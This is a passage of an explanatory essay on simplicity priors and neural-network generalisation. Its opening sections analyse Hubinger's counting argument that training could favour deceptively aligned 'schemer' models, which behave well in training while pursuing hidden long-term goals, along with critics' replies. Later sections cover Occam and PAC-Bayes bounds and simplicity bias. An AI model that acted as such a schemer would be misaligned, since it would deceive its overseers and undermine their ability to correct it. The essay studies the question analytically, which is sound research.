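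So the second parody fails against the universal prior, at least in a language like this one. It is based on how complicated the two functions are outside the training set, but the prior depends on the length of the whole program. A program for the line already contains the rule it needs for new inputs, so applying the rule to them doesn't make the program longer.

### The same count applied to goals

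For goals, Hubinger assumes that a trained model has three parts: a model of the world, a search procedure that looks for good plans, and an objective that ranks the plans. Hubinger admits that this is unrealistic. The first two parts take the same number of bits in an aligned model and in a deceptive one, so the comparison depends only on the objective. It uses three numbers:

- $a$ is the number of bits in the simplest aligned objective.
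- $l$ is the number of bits it takes to specify that the objective is a long-term one, without specifying which.
- $b$ is the number of further bits it takes to specify a particular long-term objective.

Hubinger assumes that $l < a < l + b$, which makes the aligned objective simpler than any particular deceptive one. Hubinger expects the opposite, but makes this assumption so that any advantage for schemers must come from their number.

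A random tape specifies the aligned objective with probability $2^{-a}$. It specifies some long-term objective with probability $2^{-l}$, because any continuation will do after the first $l$ bits. The ratio of schemers to aligned models is therefore

$$\frac{2^{-l}}{2^{-a}} = 2^{a-l}.$$

If $a = 30$, $l = 20$ and $b = 25$, each deceptive objective is 45 bits long, and the aligned objective has 32,768 times the weight of any one of them. But there are $2^{25}$ deceptive objectives, about 34 million, and together they have 1,024 times the weight of the aligned one.

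Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, uses a similar example to argue that any sensible prior over strings of bits makes the counting and simplicity arguments more or less equivalent. The counting argument is that the list beginning "The goal is AARDVARK", "The goal is ABACUS" is much longer than the list containing only "The goal is HELPFULNESS". The simplicity argument is that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that stops after "is" would take whatever random bits came next in memory as its goal. Byrnes considers the arguments equivalent because a shorter specification leaves more bits free.

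This also answers Turner's question in the thread about whether Hubinger had made a simplicity argument with no counting in it. Under the universal prior, a class that takes ten bits fewer to specify contains 1,024 times as many tapes, so one can describe the same difference in terms of either simplicity or number.

The equivalence is exact only if every continuation belongs to the class. An aligned objective is complete after $a$ bits, so later bits on the tape can't change it. The first $l$ bits of a long-term objective leave the goal unspecified, and the computer has to read it from the random bits that follow. In many languages, most random strings are meaningless. Even a meaningful string may specify a goal for which scheming isn't a good strategy, and Carlsmith's argument excludes such goals.

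Suppose only one continuation in 4,096 gives a working long-term goal that leads to scheming. The schemers' weight then falls from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-32}$, and the aligned objective has four times their combined weight. With these values of $a$ and $l$, schemers outweigh the aligned objective only if more than one continuation in 1,024 works. Under this supposition, specifying the class of schemers takes 32 bits, so the assumption that $l < a$ was false. Hubinger grants that one could dispute this assumption and claims only that the conclusion follows from it.

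Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, objected that the argument allows for only one objective that does well in training without being long-term. There may be many, because a model of the world could represent many things that correlate very closely with reward. Most of these objectives would not be perfectly aligned, but some could still be safe in practice, for instance if they concern only the near future. If there were 4,096 of them at 30 bits each, their combined weight would be $2^{-18}$, four times that of the schemers in Hubinger's original calculation.

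| Assumptions (with $a = 30$ and $l = 20$) | Weight of non-schemers | Weight of schemers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-scheming goal; every continuation works | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-20}$ | 1,024 to 1 for schemers |
| One non-scheming goal; one continuation in 4,096 works | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-32}$ | 4 to 1 for non-schemers |
| 4,096 non-scheming goals; every continuation works | $2^{-18}$ | $2^{-20}$ | 4 to 1 for non-schemers |
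| 4,096 non-scheming goals; one continuation in 4,096 works | $2^{-18}$ | $2^{-32}$ | 16,384 to 1 for non-schemers |

Hubinger agreed with Greenblatt and replied that more complex assumptions quickly make such models hard to handle. The example achieves its main purpose, which was to show that a counting argument for deception can be consistent with the fact that networks generalise. But the values of $a$, $l$ and $b$ are made up, and changes that nobody can currently rule out are enough to reverse the result.

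Turner doubted that the symbols added anything, and thought they formalised vague intuitions, such as the idea that a network divides neatly into these three parts, and made the argument harder to criticise. Hubinger compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can catch mistakes in the reasoning but can't show whether the assumptions are true. The formalism did make it easier to find the hidden assumption that continuations give working goals, but it provides no evidence about what share of continuations do.

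### Penalties for computation

The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. It might therefore penalise schemers only slightly for the extra reasoning that Carlsmith expects of them, since that reasoning could take many steps but need only short instructions. In response to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith wrote that the burden of this extra reasoning seemed more important than the advantage schemers might get from having simpler goals.

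A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. One version divides each program's weight by its number of steps, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program's length. This penalty is mild. A schemer that took 10% longer than the aligned model would lose about 9% of its weight, and schemers that start with an advantage of 1,024 to 1 would lose it only if they needed 1,024 times as many steps. A harsher version could halve a program's weight for every 100 steps, and then 1,000 extra steps would cancel the same advantage. A general preference for speed therefore does not determine whether schemers get more weight than aligned models.

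A circuit prior measures complexity by the number of logic gates rather than the length of a program. A program can use one instruction a thousand times by putting it in a loop, but a circuit without loops needs new gates each time. A circuit prior therefore penalises long chains of reasoning more than the universal prior does. Hubinger once thought that a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment but later concluded that it would not. Belrose thinks Hubinger is very likely wrong that the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive.

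Hubinger also uses these priors to explain why larger networks generalise better. A larger network can contain algorithms that need more computation, so simplicity has more influence on which one training finds. If this is right, a speed penalty would protect less against schemers as networks grow. But the explanation assumes that training picks the simplest algorithm that fits.

### The choice of machine

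The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which we have not yet specified. Neth compares a program that prints zeros forever with a program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The first is shorter in Python, but the second can be shorter on a computer designed to have "ten zeros and then ones" as a basic operation. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. After ten zeros, the universal prior based on the ordinary machine makes another zero more probable than a one, but the prior based on the gruesome machine may make a one more probable.

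The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$K_U(f) \le K_V(f) + c$$

for every function $f$. The proof is short. Because $U$ is universal, some set of instructions makes it imitate $V$. If one puts these instructions in front of the shortest program for $f$ on $V$, the result is a program for $f$ on $U$. The constant $c$ is the length of the instructions, and it doesn't depend on $f$.

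The constant can still be large compared with the differences that matter. Instructions only 100 bits long, less than 13 letters of ordinary computer text, would allow a function's weight to differ by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. In the example with the line, enough data would overcome any such factor, because each further point adds to the information that a memorising program has to store, while the constant stays the same.

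More training data does not help in the same way with goals. By assumption, schemers and aligned models behave equally well in training, so each new training example leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the ratio is 1,024 to 1 under one machine and 1 to 1,024 under another, both ratios will be the same after a trillion examples. Only evidence that distinguishes the two kinds of model could bring the ratios together.

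Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found a related problem for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The choice of machine does little harm to pure prediction in the long run, but AIXI has no such guarantee. If a deterministic program generates a sequence of bits, the number of mistakes the predictor makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant.

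Their clearest example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can construct a universal prior that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never rewards it again once it deviates. If the ordinary environment has only one hundredth of the weight of this punishing one, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most about 0.0099 from deviating. It will therefore do nothing if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It then never finds out what happens when it deviates, so the weight of the punishing environment never falls.

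Leike and Hutter also constructed a universal prior under which every action looks equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. On their machine, each program starts with a random string that scrambles the agent's actions before they can affect anything. They call this machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, but the theory of universal priors provides no basis for that judgement. AIXI is very different from a trained network, yet its difficulty resembles the one about goals, because in both cases a bias in the prior can persist if the data never test it.

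Neth also argues that, even for prediction, two defences of the universal prior do not work together. The first is that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering, because the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. The second is that it does not matter that the prior is uncomputable, because one can approximate it.

The reason comes from an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can construct a sequence by always adding the bit with the lower probability under the prior, given the bits so far, or 0 if both are equally likely. A program can produce this sequence because it can calculate those probabilities. But the prior never gives the next bit a probability above 50%, so it gives the complete sequence probability zero. For example, if the prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the sequence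 is all zeros, and a learner with this prior would still give the next zero a probability of 50% after seeing a million of them.

A different computable prior could easily learn to expect the zeros. So two computable priors can rule out different sequences, and the theorem that guarantees convergence between universal priors no longer applies to them. They may even move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would all exclude some patterns in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

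Neth's dilemma is therefore that a method can be guaranteed to converge or be usable in practice, but not both. Any real learner, including a neural network, is computable and so lacks the guarantee. Its built-in preferences may matter indefinitely, so the choice of one machine over another needs a justification.

### Choosing a machine that fits the facts

Hubinger argues that we should look for a machine whose prior would generalise well in practice, because we know that machine learning generalises well. The universal prior is then a rough model of what training tends to produce, and it must fit the generalisation we observe, among other conditions.

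Using a prior chosen in this way to prove that networks generalise would be circular. Another of Hubinger's arguments about larger networks has a similar problem. Hubinger reasons that anyone who believes in Occam's razor should think a learning algorithm generalises exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior. Larger networks generalise better, so on this view they must approximate one more closely. This argument infers simplicity from generalisation, so the simplicity isn't independent evidence for why the networks generalise.

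Using such a prior to draw conclusions about something else, such as goals, isn't circular. Scientists regularly fit a model to one set of facts and use it to predict others. But many machines meet the condition, and the conclusions they lead to about goals can differ by any amount.

We can build a new machine from one on which simple rules beat memorising and schemers have 1,024 times the weight of the aligned objective. If the first bit of the tape is 1, the new machine runs the old one on the rest of the tape. If the tape begins with 00000, it runs the aligned objective with the usual world model and search procedure. If the tape begins with 0 but not 00000, it runs forever and produces nothing.

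The new machine is universal, because it can do everything the old one could. Every old program is now one bit longer, so the line still outweighs the memorising programs by a factor of $2^{150}$. But the new five-bit program for the aligned model also leaves out the bits the old machine needed for the world model and the search procedure. To compare only the objectives, suppose instead that the machine makes the same change only when it reads the objective. The aligned objective then takes 5 bits, the class of schemers takes 21, and the aligned model has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times their weight. One could equally give the short code to a scheming objective, which would increase the schemers' advantage.

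The new machine is rigged, but testing whether it predicts generalisation gives no reason to reject it, because the old and new machines give the same predictions for lines, lists and every other task of that kind. To prefer the old machine, one needs either a standard of naturalness that does not depend on the machine or evidence about which goals training favours.

Belrose and Pope raise a similar problem about the word "simple". If a simple hypothesis is one with a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". We then can't decide by intuition which goals are simple and infer that training will probably produce them. Carlsmith also finds that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it is and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger defines it more precisely, as the length of the code needed to write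 down an algorithm. But code length depends on the language, and we would need further evidence to connect any particular language with SGD.

### Belrose's objections

Belrose objected that the universal prior is not really a form of indifference, but allowed that this might be a dispute about words. The objection does not change the count, because the prior has the same consequences whatever we call it. Someone still has to show that those consequences hold for trained networks.

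On that question, Belrose's stronger objection is that training adjusts the numbers in a network whose structure, size and running time are already fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose infers that the universal prior, speed priors and circuit priors are all the wrong tools, and would rather rely on research about the networks themselves. Belrose accepts that the universal prior might lead to scheming, but takes this as a reason not to use it to model machine learning.

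Hubinger replied that the criticism of the parody does not depend on the universal prior, which is only a convenient model with obvious faults. Hubinger added that one could easily restrict the search to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose doubted this and asked for an example.

The 280-bit tapes from the line example all have the same length, but $2^{230}$ of them compute the line and only $2^{80}$ memorise the data. A fixed size is therefore compatible with a strong preference for short rules, as long as the space a short rule leaves unused has no effect on the output. A network can have such unused space. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

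This answers the objection in principle but does not show that real networks work this way. The computer stops reading the tape when the program is complete. A network has no such rule, and in general all its weights take part in the calculation. One has to measure whether simple functions really occupy more of its parameter space.

The fixed running time also changes what a speed prior can mean. A standard network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size, whatever function it computes, so an algorithm gains nothing by finishing early. Running time limits an algorithm only if it needs more sequential steps than the network has layers. Extra reasoning would count against a schemer only if it used capacity the network needed for its task, or did not fit in the network at all. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can run for much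 longer than a single pass through its layers.

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects networks to the universal prior more fully, deriving a limit on the prediction errors of Bayesian learning on neural networks using a version of Solomonoff's method with bounded computation. This makes it harder to dismiss the universal prior merely because networks are finite. But a Bayesian learner considers all parameter settings and weights them by how well they fit the data, whereas SGD follows a single path from one starting point. The result therefore applies to ordinary training only if SGD tends to find roughly the same solutions that the Bayesian learner would weight most heavily.

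## Can generalisation be proved from simplicity?

One can prove that a short hypothesis will probably generalise if it fits enough data, but not that such a hypothesis exists. The proof does not assume that the world is simple, but its usefulness depends on the world and on the language used to write the hypotheses.

### The classical theory

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematics of learning from examples, assumes that the training examples and the new examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which can be any distribution. A hypothesis is any rule the learner might end up with for producing outputs. Its true error is the chance that it gets a new example wrong, and its training error is the share of training examples that it gets wrong. The aim is to prove an upper limit on the gap between the two errors.

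If someone picks a hypothesis before seeing the data, its error on the training examples estimates its error on new examples, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of a population. By Hoeffding's inequality, with $m$ training examples, the chance that the two errors differ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. But a learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, and if it has enough hypotheses to choose from, one of them will fit the training examples by luck.

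The classical solution is uniform convergence, a limit on the gap that holds for every hypothesis in the learner's class at once. If the class has $N$ members, the chance that at least one of them is misleading is at most $N$ times the chance for a single one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every member therefore has a gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 2.5 percentage points for a class of 1,000 hypotheses, and 59 points for a class of $2^{10{,}000}$.

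Infinite classes need another measure of size, their capacity. For yes/no questions, this is usually the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points that aren't in a row in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that capacity is not a count of parameters. The sine curves $\sin \alpha x$ have only the parameter $\alpha$, yet their capacity is infinite. The central theorem of the classical theory is that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its capacity is finite, and a lower capacity gives a tighter limit.

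For neural networks, these limits are usually vacuous, meaning that they allow an error at least as high as guessing would give. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights. Their training set had 55,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. With 72 units, the first layer alone has 56,448 weights, which is more than the number of images and enough to make the limit useless.

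### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 made it hard to maintain that training can reach only a small part of what a network could compute, and that the capacity that matters is therefore much lower than the network's full capacity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on new images because the random labels had no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new images, even with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off.

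A uniform limit on the gap between training error and true error depends on the class of hypotheses and the number of examples, but not on the labels. With ten kinds of image, a network that fits random labels perfectly has a training error of 0% and a true error of 90%, so any valid limit for the hypotheses that training can reach must be at least 90 percentage points. The same limit applies to networks trained on the true labels, although their actual gap may be only a few points. A better limit has to depend on the particular hypothesis that training finds.

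### The Occam bound

The Occam bound depends on the weight that a hypothesis $h$ has under a prior $p$, which one must fix before seeing the data. If $h$ fits all $m$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error is at most

$$\epsilon(h) = \frac{\ln(1/p(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. A hypothesis with a true error above $\epsilon$ gets each example right with a probability below $1-\epsilon$. The chance that it fits all $m$ examples is therefore below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$.
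2. Give each hypothesis its own threshold, the $\epsilon(h)$ above. For this value, $e^{-\epsilon(h)m} = p(h)\,\delta$.
3. Add up these chances for all hypotheses. Because the prior's weights sum to at most one, the chance that any hypothesis fits the data despite an error above its threshold is at most $\delta$.
4. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every hypothesis that fits has an error no higher than its threshold. This includes the one that the learner picks, however it picks.

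Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis of $n$ bits has weight $2^{-n}$. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a 100-bit hypothesis that fits has an error of at most $(69.3 + 4.6)/10{,}000$, which is under 0.74%. A hypothesis that memorises 10,000 yes/no answers needs at least 10,000 bits, so the limit on its error is at least 69%, above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the simplification at the end of step 1, the limit for 10,000 bits would be 50.02%, almost exactly the error rate of guessing.

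A hypothesis that makes some training errors gets a weaker guarantee. Wilson gives the version that follows from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the 100-bit hypothesis, the added term is 6.1 percentage points.

The proof doesn't require short hypotheses to be more likely to be true, or the learner to use the prior. As Wilson stresses, any prior gives a valid bound, and a badly chosen one only makes the bound loose. But the prior must be chosen before seeing the training data. Someone who chose it afterwards could give all its weight to the memorising hypothesis, and would get an error bound of 0.046% for a rule that contains no information about new inputs.

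### What the bounds achieve for real networks

In the usual 32-bit format, even a network with 471,000 weights takes up about 15 million bits, far too many for 55,000 examples. Most of these bits hardly matter, because one can change the weights a little without affecting the answers. The PAC-Bayes theorem takes advantage of this by replacing the single hypothesis with a probability distribution $Q$ over parameter settings. If $Q$ makes no training errors, its average true error is at most

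$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{m-1},$$

where $P$ is the prior and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ is from it. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region that holds a share $V$ of its weight, the divergence is $\ln(1/V)$. A region with a large share therefore gets a low limit, even if it would take millions of bits to specify any one setting inside it.

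Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the theorem that allows training errors. They trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then searched for a wide distribution around the trained weights that kept the training error low and stayed close to a prior centred on the random starting weights. For the network with 471,000 weights, the divergence from the prior was 5,144, equivalent to about 7,400 bits. This proved an error of at most 16.1% for a network that draws its weights from the distribution, compared with a measured error of about 3.4%. For their largest network, with 2.4 million weights, the bound was 22.3%. When they trained on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore be lower for true labels than for random ones, while a uniform bound has to be the same for both.

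Other researchers later obtained bounds for larger image networks by compressing them. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of image. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a bound of 40.9% for ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training images in a thousand categories, so random guessing would almost always be wrong.

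*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on how often language models mispredict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It tests published LLaMA2 models, rounded to two bits per weight, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The model with 7 billion weights is wrong at most 47.5% of the time, and the one with 70 billion at most 58.3%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The larger model fits the text better, but its limit is higher because its size adds about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the smaller model.

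This result covers only a narrow kind of generalisation, because the limit applies to contexts from the data set with the next token drawn again, not to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative, because many contexts can continue in many ways. They also show that the limit reflects more than word frequencies. For GPT-2, an older language model, they proved a loss of at most 7.6 bits per token, while the best limit for simple statistics of short word sequences was 10.5.

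In a separate experiment, they trained models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the structured ones. One would expect this if the structured sequences take fewer bits to store.

Bounds can also become tighter as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compares language models each trained on about 20 tokens per weight. In a typical case, the bound on the generalisation gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2 nats and a loss of about 11 nats from guessing. The bound falls with size partly because rounding the weights reduces accuracy less in larger models.

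Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes in during training by adding up how far the loss at each step exceeds the final loss. The total grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so the information per training token fell as the models grew. But they concede that this shows only that the complexity is low, not why.

Fine-tuning a model that has already learned a great deal allows tighter bounds. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion weights on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a large update to the weights, then trained a much smaller update to imitate it. They could prove an accuracy only 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy,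 and clearly above the original model's. Judging by the size of the penalty in their bounds, the final update takes up roughly a kilobyte or less.

The original model takes up gigabytes, but it does not count towards the bound because it is part of the prior. The result therefore helps explain why a small change generalises, given what the model had already learned, but not why the earlier training was so useful. The result also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems, which is hard to guarantee when the problems come from public collections. It covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. For any other source, Zhu and colleagues need a sample of problems with correct answers, which amounts to an ordinary test.

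These bounds are interesting because they connect a network's good performance on new data to a measurable property of the trained network. A test set is enough to measure the performance itself. Dziugaite and Roy's 10,000 test images determined the error to within about half a percentage point.

### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems rule out any proof that a learner generalises regardless of where its data come from. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two. The first extends the seven-bit result, that every learner averages 50% on unseen inputs, to all yes/no problems. The second states that for every learner there is a task it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly.

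The Occam bound is consistent with this because it is useful only if a short hypothesis fits the data. Suppose the labels of 10,000 inputs are coin tosses. There are at most $2^{100}$ complete programs of up to 100 bits, and each fits all the labels with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most $2^{-9{,}900}$, or about one in $10^{2{,}980}$. The bound still holds, but almost certainly no short hypothesis fits the labels.

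If a short program fit the coin tosses by luck, it would still be wrong half the time on new inputs. The 99% confidence applies to the whole procedure of drawing the data and then looking for a fit, so it does not mean that 99% of the short hypotheses that fit will generalise.

Whether a short hypothesis fits the data depends on where the data come from and on the language in which hypotheses are written. The universal prior also depends on the choice of language. In a badly chosen language, the useful hypotheses would be so long that the bounds on their error would be vacuous.

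The hypotheses don't need to be simple. Suppose we list $2^{100}$ very complicated ones before seeing the data and give each a weight of $2^{-100}$. If one of them fits 10,000 examples, its error is again under 0.74% with 99% confidence. The proof works because only a few hypotheses can have a large weight. Favouring short descriptions is one way to choose those few, but it works well only if one of them is close to the truth.

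### Is there a gap in the explanation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning lack a theorem like the classical one, which connects the simplicity of a class of hypotheses, in the sense of low capacity, to generalisation. Researchers who offer the recent explanations reason that many hypotheses fit the data perfectly, so training must favour some of them. They call the favoured hypotheses simple, because they have small weights, smooth outputs or short descriptions, and conclude that this simplicity is why networks generalise.

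Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the conclusion. In their view, a substantial assumption about which models are good looks like an application of Occam's razor because it is described with the word "simplicity".

This seems right for small weights and smooth outputs. Some theorems use the size of a trained network's weights, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these theorems place the network in a class and prove uniform convergence for that class. The resulting bounds are usually vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly.

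When simplicity means a short description, the Occam bound looks like a counterexample, because it is a theorem that depends on the length of an individual hypothesis and does not require a class of low capacity. In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this kind depend on a prior and are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under that prior. They regard this compressibility as an assumption about the learning problem.

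This objection is only partly convincing, because the classical theory is conditional in a similar way. A simple class guarantees a small gap, but the true error is small only if something in the class fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this and still value the guarantee, because it requires no assumption about which hypotheses are good. But the square-root version of the Occam bound also limits the gap for every hypothesis, whatever the source of the data.

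The bound even fits into structural risk minimisation, a method that they count as classical. This method arranges hypotheses in a sequence of classes and gives looser bounds for classes of higher capacity. Putting the hypotheses of $n$ bits into the $n$th class gives essentially the Occam bound, and Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about Wilson's version of it. We also do not have to assume that a trained network is compressible, since we can compress it and measure the file size.

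So a theorem does connect short descriptions of individual models to generalisation. But the list of complicated hypotheses supports a related point from Sterkenburg and colleagues, that it matters how few hypotheses there are, not how simple each one is.

The bound is also loose when a network fits noisy data perfectly, a case central to their puzzle. Suppose a short rule determines the labels, except that one in ten is flipped at random. A hypothesis that fits 10,000 such labels must encode which ones are flipped, which takes about 4,700 bits. The bound then guarantees only that its error is below about 33%, while the lowest possible error on new labels is 10%. If a network fits all the noise and still has an error near 10% on new labels, the Occam bound cannot explain why its error is so low.

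### Are real data compressible?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a preference for short descriptions suits real data, because such data are highly compressible. They support this by using trained networks to compress labels. If a network gives a label the probability $q$, the label takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to encode, so labels that the network predicts confidently and correctly take few bits. The total length also includes the size of the compressed network.

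Suppose that 10,000 yes/no labels take 3,000 bits in this code and the network takes 1,000, for a total of 4,000 bits instead of 10,000. At most one in $2^{5{,}999}$ of all possible sets of labels has such a short description, so these labels are almost certainly not random. Goldblum and colleagues found large reductions in length for CIFAR-10 and for most of the data tables they tried.

Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for images on tables of data, such as airline delays, treating each entry in a row as a pixel. Although the tables had no spatial structure, compression bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance on new data. They conclude that very different kinds of data share a structure that suits neural networks.

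For a particular network and data set, the Occam bound uses the training error and the network's compressed size to put an upper limit on the true error. If that limit is low, we can show that the network generalises without assuming that the world is simple. We only have to assume that the examples are independent draws from the same source.

However, it comes close to restating the assumption when used as a general explanation of why networks generalise. Goldblum and colleagues measured compressibility largely with trained networks, so their results show that networks found short descriptions of these data. Expecting the same on the next task means generalising from past tasks to new ones, and the Occam bound justifies this only if the tasks are also independent draws from one source.

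Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related objection to the claim that the world is simple. They write that the success of machine learning may be evidence for the claim, but that they want an explanation of that success. The objection is not decisive, because one can infer a cause from the effect it explains, as a doctor infers flu from a fever. But the claim explains little unless one can say what kind of simplicity the world has without referring to what networks learn easily.

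They suggest more modest explanations. The way people collect and label data may produce simple patterns, or particular kinds of data may have their own structure. They cite Batterman and Woodward's argument that real-world images have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit, and Teney and colleagues' finding that the simplicity bias of standard networks works well for images but not for tables. That finding is compatible with the results of Goldblum and colleagues, since a network can do much better than chance on a table even if one with a different bias would do better still. But it suggests that no single preference for simplicity is best for every kind of data.

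Even if the data have a short description, training might not find it. The networks in the random-label experiment could memorise random labels, so they could have memorised the true labels too. The compressibility of the data does not explain why the networks instead learned something that generalises.

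## Do real networks prefer simple functions?

Most standard networks favour simple functions even before training. With random weights, such a network usually computes a simple function, although simple functions are a tiny fraction of those it could compute. This could explain why a network that can memorise its training labels learns something more general instead. But the bias depends on the network's design, and different measures of simplicity sometimes give conflicting results.

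### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the rule that links each parameter setting to the function it computes. They call this rule the parameter-function map,

$$\mathcal{M}:\Theta\to\mathcal{F},\qquad \theta\mapsto f_\theta,$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of parameter settings and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions. If one draws the weights at random, each function $f$ has a probability $P(f)$, which is the share of random settings that compute it. One can estimate these probabilities as follows:

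1. Draw all the weights at random.
2. Give the network every possible input and record its answers, which together make up the function.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each function appears.
4. Plot each function's frequency against its complexity.

The network has to be small, or no function will appear twice in the sample. Valle Pérez and colleagues used one that takes seven bits as input and outputs one bit. It has two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, units that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. The network can compute almost all of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible functions. The largest sample contained 10 billion random parameter settings.

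If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice in 10 billion draws would be about $1.5 \times 10^{-19}$. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, the thousandth most common about 0.001%, and the rarest about $3 \times 10^{-41}$. No sample could cover most of these ranks, so the full range is an extrapolation. The curve hardly changed when the experimenters drew the weights from other distributions.

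To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a list of 128 answers and applied Lempel–Ziv compression. This method cuts the list into chunks, ending each chunk as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the list. A more repetitive list gives fewer, longer chunks, so it counts as less complex. All the frequent functions had low complexity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a result in algorithmic information theory:

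$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is an approximate measure of complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. The idea is that a probable function must have a short description. Someone who knew the network's design and the distribution of its weights could list all functions in order of probability. A function with a probability of one in a million would be among the first million, so its position would take at most 20 bits to write down. The description must also include the network's design, however, and for seven-bit functions this would probably take more space than the 128 answers themselves. The theory therefore guarantees little for such a small network, and the evidence comes from the experiment.

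The inequality is also only an upper limit. It implies that complicated functions are rare, but some simple functions may be rare too.

The network's test error rose with the complexity of the function it was learning. On random functions, it did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

Larger networks require a different method, since even 1,000 images have $2^{1000}$ possible yes/no labellings. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers. For a four-layer image network and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, the more probable labellings were again simpler. They also estimated the probability that a random network would match the training labels of 10,000 images exactly. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random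 ones.

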